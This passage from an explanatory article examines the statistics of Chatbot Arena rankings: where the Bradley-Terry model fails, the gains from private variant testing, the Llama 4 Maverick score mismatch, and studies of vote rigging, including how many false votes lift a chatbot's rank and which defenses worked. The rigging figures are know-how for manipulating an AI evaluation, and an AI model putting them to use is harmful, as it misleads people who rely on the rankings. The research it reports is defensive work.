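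The gain was much smaller for real rankings of sushi, where accuracy rose from 65% to 68%. Some kinds of sushi are more popular with almost everyone, so a model can predict many choices without using any correlations.

Pairwise votes can still show whether a group of pairs chosen beforehand is more decisive than the rest, so Bakshi and colleagues first sorted the chatbots into families.

### A test with three answers

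The multipliers show that the product rule fails for pairs, but only menus of three or more answers can test Luce's choice axiom directly. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had eight chatbots, including four closely related pairs, answer 200 prompts from Arena. Four AI models then made 138,400 judgments, each time picking the best of two or three anonymous answers.

The main comparison involved a chatbot S and an unrelated rival T. The third answer came either from S's sibling or from another unrelated chatbot about as strong as the sibling. Under the axiom, the odds of T over S should be the same in both cases. They were about 11% higher when the third answer came from the sibling, a rise of 0.10 in log-odds (interval 0.05 to 0.16). The sibling took votes mostly from S, much as the second recording does in Debreu's objection.

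But when Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the rise shrank to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. It was still clear for two of the four judges. Siblings also tended to do well on the same prompts, which can shift the combined odds even if every choice on a given prompt follows Luce's rule. The experiment is good evidence that near-copies compete with each other over a mix of prompts, but weaker evidence that they do so on a single prompt.

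AI judges may also choose differently from people. Bakshi and colleagues looked for the same effect in PRISM, a set of human ratings in which participants saw up to four answers at once. They found clear evidence of it for only one pair of related chatbots, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Cycles

The Bradley-Terry model gives the wrong odds for votes between related chatbots, but the one with the higher score still wins more often. A true cycle, in which most voters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, is a more serious failure because no ranking can agree with all three results.

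*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes three levels of consistency. All three apply when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time.

| Condition | What it requires of A's win rate against C |
|---|---|
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the higher of the other two rates |
| Moderate | At least the lower of the two |
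| Weak | At least 50% |

A true cycle violates even the weak condition.

Mixing different kinds of prompts can create a cycle. In this example, code, essays and math each make up a third of all prompts, and the Bradley-Terry model fits each kind perfectly.

| Prompts | Scores of A, B and C | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 2, 1, 0 | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Essays | 0, 2, 1 | 12% | 73% | 73% |
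| Math | 1, 0, 2 | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| All prompts | 0, 0, 0 | 53% | 53% | 53% |

The last row shows a cycle that doesn't exist within any kind of prompt. A single fit to all the votes gives the three chatbots equal scores. Although the chatbots have very different strengths, the cycle is weak, with a win rate of 52.7% in each pair. Detecting that rate with 80% power would take about 2,700 decisive votes per pair.

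Groups of people with different tastes can produce cycles in the same way. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if five or more people each rank three answers in a random order, the probability of a cycle in their majority preferences stays above a fixed positive level, however large the group. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that cycles in a language model's own choices arise similarly, because its answers mix several consistent orderings.

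Many apparent cycles are due to chance. Even if three chatbots are equally good, the votes on each pair will usually slightly favor one chatbot in the pair. Two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise leaders form a cycle, so a cycle appears 25% of the time.

Xing's study tested how well one score per chatbot fits 15,001 decisive Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the pairs' log-odds unexplained. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model, chance alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half wins.

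Xing calls the unexplained part cyclic because it appears when log-odds don't sum to zero around a loop of chatbots. This can happen without a true cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Overly decisive votes between related chatbots would also contribute to it. Xing found no single group of three that stood out after allowing for the number of groups examined.

Strong cycles are probably rare. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes that large violations of transitivity seldom occur in competitions between players, because a player who is good at one skill tends to be good at others. Arena's votes also give little reason to expect many strong cycles, because statistical models that can represent cycles predict the votes barely better than models that can't.

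### Comparing remedies

The fairest way to compare models is on held-out votes, which were not used to fit them. A common measure is log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual vote. Lower is better, and guessing 50% for every decisive vote gives a loss of 0.693. The results below come from different sets of Arena votes, so only their rough size is comparable.

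| Remedy | Extra numbers | Result on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|
| Multipliers and tie terms for relatives (nested logit) | 6 in total | Loss falls by 0.00096 overall and by 0.0066 between relatives |
| Several numbers per chatbot | 4 per chatbot | Loss falls by at most 0.0002 overall |
| Prompt-specific scores | A trained language model | Gain several times that of ordinary scores over guessing |
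| A flexible curve | One curve | No Arena result, tested on sports |

For two chatbots in the same group, nested logit divides the score gap by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the gap by 1.37 is the same as dividing it by 0.73, so the multipliers for relatives are a nested logit fitted to pairs. Most of the improvement from these multipliers came from predicting ties. Without the tie terms, they lowered the loss for decisive votes between relatives by only 0.00029. Even so, they corrected about half of the error in the ordinary scores, which put the log-odds about 9% too close to zero. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the 2024 multipliers unchanged to the 2025 votes, they couldn't establish that the multipliers predicted the winner any better.

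A model that gives each chatbot several numbers instead of one can represent cycles, because a chatbot's strength can depend on its opponent. Tang, Wang and Jin compared such a model with Elo by predicting each vote from the earlier ones. Its loss on Arena was 0.6611, slightly worse than Elo's 0.6607. Using each pair's past win rate was worse still, at 0.6619. In their simulations, complex models did badly when each player had few games, but that probably doesn't explain the Arena result, because the chatbots averaged about 23,000 battles each. More likely, these votes contain little structure that extra numbers could capture. In the card game Hearthstone, the same model beat Elo, with a loss of 0.6847 against 0.6898.

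Prompts make a much larger difference. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes to give each chatbot a Bradley-Terry score for a given prompt, and tested it on 41,507 other votes. They also used it to send each new prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. On Arena, the best version of this system scored 1,389 points, 25 more than the strongest single chatbot it could choose.

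The usual alternative is to fit each category separately, which works well for large categories. But only 0.6% of Arena's prompts are about SQL, a language for databases. Frick and colleagues estimated that a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, so the site would have to collect nearly a million votes overall. Frick and colleagues' model shares information between prompts and came close to a category's ranking from 100 to 250 of its prompts. It still assumes that the product rule holds for each prompt, so it can't correct votes that break the rule within a single prompt.

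Grouping votes by both language and task also reveals differences that an overall ranking hides. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), rankings from these groups implied more lopsided win rates than rankings from random groups of votes. This comparison matters because small samples produce lopsided win rates by chance. The study proposes publishing a small set of rankings chosen to cover most users' needs.

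In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) kept one score per competitor but let the data determine the curve that converts score gaps into win rates, provided that it never slopes downward. The method starts with ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, then alternates between fitting the curve and refitting the scores. Yamasaki reports better prediction and ranking on football, baseball and tennis data.

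This method could correct for careless votes, which flatten the curve relating score gap to win rate in the same way for every pair. It couldn't correct the odds between related chatbots, because it gives any two pairs with the same score gap the same win rate. It also couldn't represent a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

### When the order survives

The leaderboard can rank chatbots correctly even if the odds it implies are wrong. Correcting for related chatbots in the 2024 votes changed scores by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8. No chatbot moved more than three places, and no two siblings swapped order. About 89% of votes were between unrelated chatbots, so votes between related ones had little influence on the scores.

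Tang, Wang and Jin proved more generally that if every pair of chatbots is equally likely to be compared, then with enough votes, Bradley-Terry ranks the chatbots by average win rate. This ranking is correct if the votes also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If some pairs are compared more often than others, the ranking can be wrong even under strong stochastic transitivity, which is one reason for Arena to reweight its votes.

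Weak transitivity doesn't guarantee that a single score per chatbot will rank the head-to-head winner first. In an example from Xing, voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. There is no cycle, and A beats both of the others, but if every pair meets equally often, B ranks first because its average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%. Xing's explanation is that voters easily notice what makes C worse than B but often miss what makes A better than either.

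A company deciding whether to release a new version of its chatbot needs to know the new version's win rate against the old one more than either version's rank. Bakshi and colleagues simulated this decision with the multipliers from the 2024 votes. With 3,000 votes spread over unrelated opponents, the estimated win rate between the two versions was typically off by 2.7 percentage points, mostly because of bias. The typical error was about the same, 2.8 points, with only 300 direct votes between the two versions.

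## Selective reporting and vote manipulation

If a company tests several versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest score, that score will tend to be too high even if every vote was honest. Other people may also cast dishonest votes. The incentive is large because, according to Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, people now use Arena's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

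### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer privately tests 27 variants of a chatbot that all have a true score of 1,400, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. Some variants will score above 1,400 by luck and others below. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will be about 1,410 on average.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the highest score |
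|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 11.2 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the excess as the standard error times √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants. For 27 variants this gives 12.8 points, which is an upper limit on the average excess.

The usual confidence interval does not account for this selection. A 95% interval around the score of the best of 27 equally good variants contains the true score only about half the time.

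Real variants differ in quality, so testing also helps the developer find a better one. The next table shows how much of the winner's lead over the average variant is due to quality rather than chance, again with 27 variants and a standard error of 5.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 41 | 39 | 2 |

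In the last row, the published score is nearly right. But a rival that could test only one variant would still be at a disadvantage, because it could not choose the best of several.

Fresh votes on the chosen variant reduce the excess in its score that came from luck. If the site adds 3,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones, an excess of 10 points falls to 5. Reducing it to 1 point takes 27,000 fresh votes. Dropping the old votes would remove the excess immediately.

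### Private variants on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written mostly by researchers at Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous chatbots who had made them. On the main leaderboard they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from universities. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for prompts with images. These counts are approximate because chatbots can be wrong about their maker, and the researchers couldn't identify 14 others.

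The researchers also submitted variants of their own. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other chatbots between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their 17-point difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

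The two sides disagreed most about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues estimated a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires measured scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than measurement error alone would produce.

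Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This matches the first table, so it appears to measure only luck, whereas the larger estimates also include real differences between variants. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good, which is reasonable where variants really differ. But 11 points of luck would be enough to change the order at the top of the leaderboard, where gaps are often smaller.

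Arena also denied favoring large companies. It said any developer could test several variants if the site had capacity, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI or xAI. It added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, it promised to state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that smaller developers could easily have missed this.

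### Who gets the data

A developer whose chatbot takes part in a battle can see the prompt, so developers whose chatbots appear in more battles get more data about what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%. By their estimate, 83 models with downloadable weights but restrictive licenses had received a combined 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models a combined 8.9%.

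LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9% of the data, and that the study's figure of 8.8% left out well-known open models such as Llama. The study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the dispute was mostly about which models to call open. Either way, the data was concentrated, with two companies receiving about as much as 124 open models combined.

Part of the difference came from how often each chatbot appeared. On their busiest days, one Google chatbot and one OpenAI chatbot each took part in 34% of the battles the researchers collected. The highest daily share for any chatbot from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Busiest days overstate each company's usual share, but luck can't explain a tenfold difference in samples of 100 or more battles. Arena attributed the difference to its practice of showing top-rated chatbots more often.

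To test whether the data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena battles. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. The researchers also gave each version MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training material from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
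|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by a relative 112%, while the knowledge score didn't improve. LMArena objected that the test used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself.

The experiment is good evidence that Arena data is valuable, but weaker evidence that models trained on it improve only at Arena. The data may teach a model to answer open-ended questions better, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect. Repeated prompts are a more direct concern, because a developer with one month's prompts has already seen some of the prompts its models will be tested on the next month. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared word for word in January 2025.

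### Retired chatbots

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public chatbots had almost stopped appearing in battles by the spring of 2025, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary chatbots and 88% to 89% of open ones.

Retiring a chatbot can distort the scores if prompts change. In a simulation with four chatbots and two kinds of task, chatbot B beat chatbot D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first thousand battles were mostly of the first kind and the next thousand mostly of the second. When D retired halfway, B kept the benefit of its early wins without the later losses to D, and the final order of the four chatbots was different from when D stayed until the end.

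The simulation shows that this can happen, but its reversal between tasks is extreme, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is on Arena. But the mix of prompts on Arena does change. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Giving every pair of chatbots equal weight doesn't solve the problem, because a retired chatbot's battles still contain only old prompts.

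A second simulation, in which some groups of chatbots were poorly connected, also produced a wrong ranking. This is less of a worry on Arena because it keeps old battles in the calculation and requires many votes for each chatbot.

### Arena's present rules

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five main recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy in 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
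|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Only the developer gets the scores of unreleased variants and can withdraw them during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but the site must have capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open chatbots | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public chatbots usually have equal chances of appearing |
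| List every retired chatbot | Arena keeps a public list |

In its reply, Arena had also promised to mark a chatbot's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once. Arena instead adopted a broader "preliminary" label, which applies to every released chatbot that it first tested anonymously but has no fixed vote threshold.

The label is a useful warning, and fresh votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. Arena could remove that effect sooner by scoring released chatbots only on fresh votes. It is able to do this, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

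Readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried, which is the main gap. With the number of variants and the standard error, anyone could estimate how much to subtract from a score for luck. Developers also receive conversations from the tests of their unreleased variants, so a company that tests many variants still collects more data.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the version people could download.

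Meta's announcement called the tested version experimental, but many readers took the score to describe the public model. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. Arena released more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, whose answers were often long, chatty and full of emojis. It then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd.

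Luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add only about 10 points, so voters probably liked one version's answers much more than the other's.

Arena changed its policy after the episode. Its current rules on public availability and matching versions should prevent another such mismatch, but they don't stop developers from tuning the public version to voters' tastes, which developers may consider acceptable.

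### How many false votes move a ranking

Researchers have estimated the effect of false votes by adding them to records of past votes, not to the live site. For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers from Google and several universities worked with Arena's developers. The study assumed that a false voter could recognize one chosen chatbot's answers 95% of the time, would vote only when that chatbot seemed to be in the battle, and would face no defenses from the site.

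| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to first | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |

The number of votes is small, but each one took about 65 prompts because the chosen chatbot rarely appeared. Limits on each person's use of the site therefore make such a campaign much harder. Arena said at the time that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

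False votes can also help a chatbot that isn't in the battle, by lowering a close rival's score. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) added 20,000 false votes to 1.7 million real ones. False votes only in the chosen chatbot's battles raised it by 4 places on average, and false votes in all battles raised it by about 10. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary people reduced the gain by only one or two places. The gain fell by about half when the false voter couldn't identify the chatbots in half of the battles.

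Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied vote manipulation in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using about 100,000 votes on 55 chatbots. Up to 10,000 false votes raised some chatbots by as many as 20 places, and fewer than 2,000 were enough for a gain of two or three. Chatbots just below a cluster of close rivals were the easiest to move.

The number of false votes needed to raise a model's rank grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes in November 2026, so moving a model up two or three places there might take up to about 180,000 false votes. Leaderboards with around 100,000 votes are much easier to manipulate.

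New chatbots are an exception because their scores are based on few votes, even on a large leaderboard. If a chatbot has won half of its 3,000 decisive votes, 50 false wins would raise its score by about 6 points. But if 427 chatbots appear equally often, a person would have to go through about 10,700 battles to encounter it 50 times.

### Honest votes, distorted rankings

Fleisig and colleagues also studied two kinds of manipulation in which every vote is honest. In one, someone promotes a chatbot by adding copies of an unrelated chatbot that does badly against it but well against its rivals. This works because Bradley-Terry scores depend on which opponents are on the leaderboard. Ten copies raised a chatbot by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven were more typical.

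In the other method, people send many prompts of a kind the favored chatbot handles well and then vote for the better answer. Up to 10,000 such battles also raised chatbots by as many as 15 places. Combining the two methods raised chatbots by up to 45 places.

Arena's reweighting doesn't prevent manipulation through many similar submissions, because each copy creates new pairs that count in full. A limit on similar submissions would prevent it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving each group of prompts equal weight, so that a large number of prompts of one kind can't dominate. Someone then has to decide which groups deserve equal weight, and a language with few speakers could end up counting as much as English.

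### Which defenses worked

By January 2025, Arena already limited how fast people could use the site, blocked bots and looked for malicious users. It was adding reCAPTCHA, a test that separates people from bots, and logins. The researchers who worked with Arena concluded that these measures substantially raise the cost of manipulation. Other defenses had mixed results in simulations:

| Defense | Result | Tested by |
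|---|---|---|
| Suspend people who repeat the same verdict many times | Removed 80% of the gain from the simplest false voting, but varied votes evade it | Min and colleagues |
| Flag people with unusual voting patterns | Caught some strategies but missed others | Min and colleagues |
| Discard unlikely results | Cut the largest gains from about 10 places to 6 or 7 | Min and colleagues |
| Give more weight to wins by highly ranked chatbots | Cut the largest gain from copies from 15 places to 8, but slightly raised the average gain | Fleisig and colleagues |

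Discarding unlikely results also removes honest votes. At the strictest setting, the filter removed any vote against a chatbot that had more than a 70% chance of winning. If voters prefer A to B 75% of the time, it would discard every vote for B, and A would appear to win every battle between them. The filter would exaggerate the large gaps in the ranking and still leave most of the manipulation in place.

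### Unusual voters

Testing a person's whole voting record is fairer than testing single votes, because anyone can pick an unpopular answer now and then. Chiang and colleagues proposed a test for abnormal voters that adds up −2 ln p over a person's votes, where p is each vote's p-value. If 20% of earlier voters chose B over A, a vote for B gets a p-value of about 0.2 and adds 3.2 to the total, while a vote for A adds nothing.

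If the site checks a person once, after ten votes, and accepts a 5% risk of flagging an ordinary voter, the threshold is 31.4. A person who always chose the side that 20% of voters choose would reach 32.2 and be flagged. With pairs that split 90 to 10, a person would be flagged for choosing the less popular side in seven of the ten votes. But with pairs that split 60 to 40, choosing the less popular side all ten times would add up to only 18.3.

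The test is therefore most likely to wrongly flag people whose tastes differ from a large majority's. It can't distinguish someone who votes against the majority to promote a chatbot from someone who sincerely prefers plain, short answers. It is also poor at catching people who promote an already popular chatbot, since most of their votes look normal. And it doesn't work on someone who votes only once or twice, so a campaign spread over many people or accounts could go undetected.

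Removing honest voters who disagree with the majority changes the scores and can make the ranking look more certain. Suppose 85% of voters prefer A to B nine times in ten, and the other 15% prefer B nine times in ten. A wins 78% of all votes, a lead of 220 points. If the site removed the second group, A would win 90% and lead by 382 points.

Arena said its September 2025 filter for abnormal voters targets people who vote arbitrarily instead of judging the quality of the answers. The changelog does not state how the filter identifies these voters or how many votes it removed. Arena has a good reason to keep the threshold secret, since false voters could stay just below it if they knew it. But it could still publish the share of votes removed and the ranking with and without them, which would show whether the filter affects the order.
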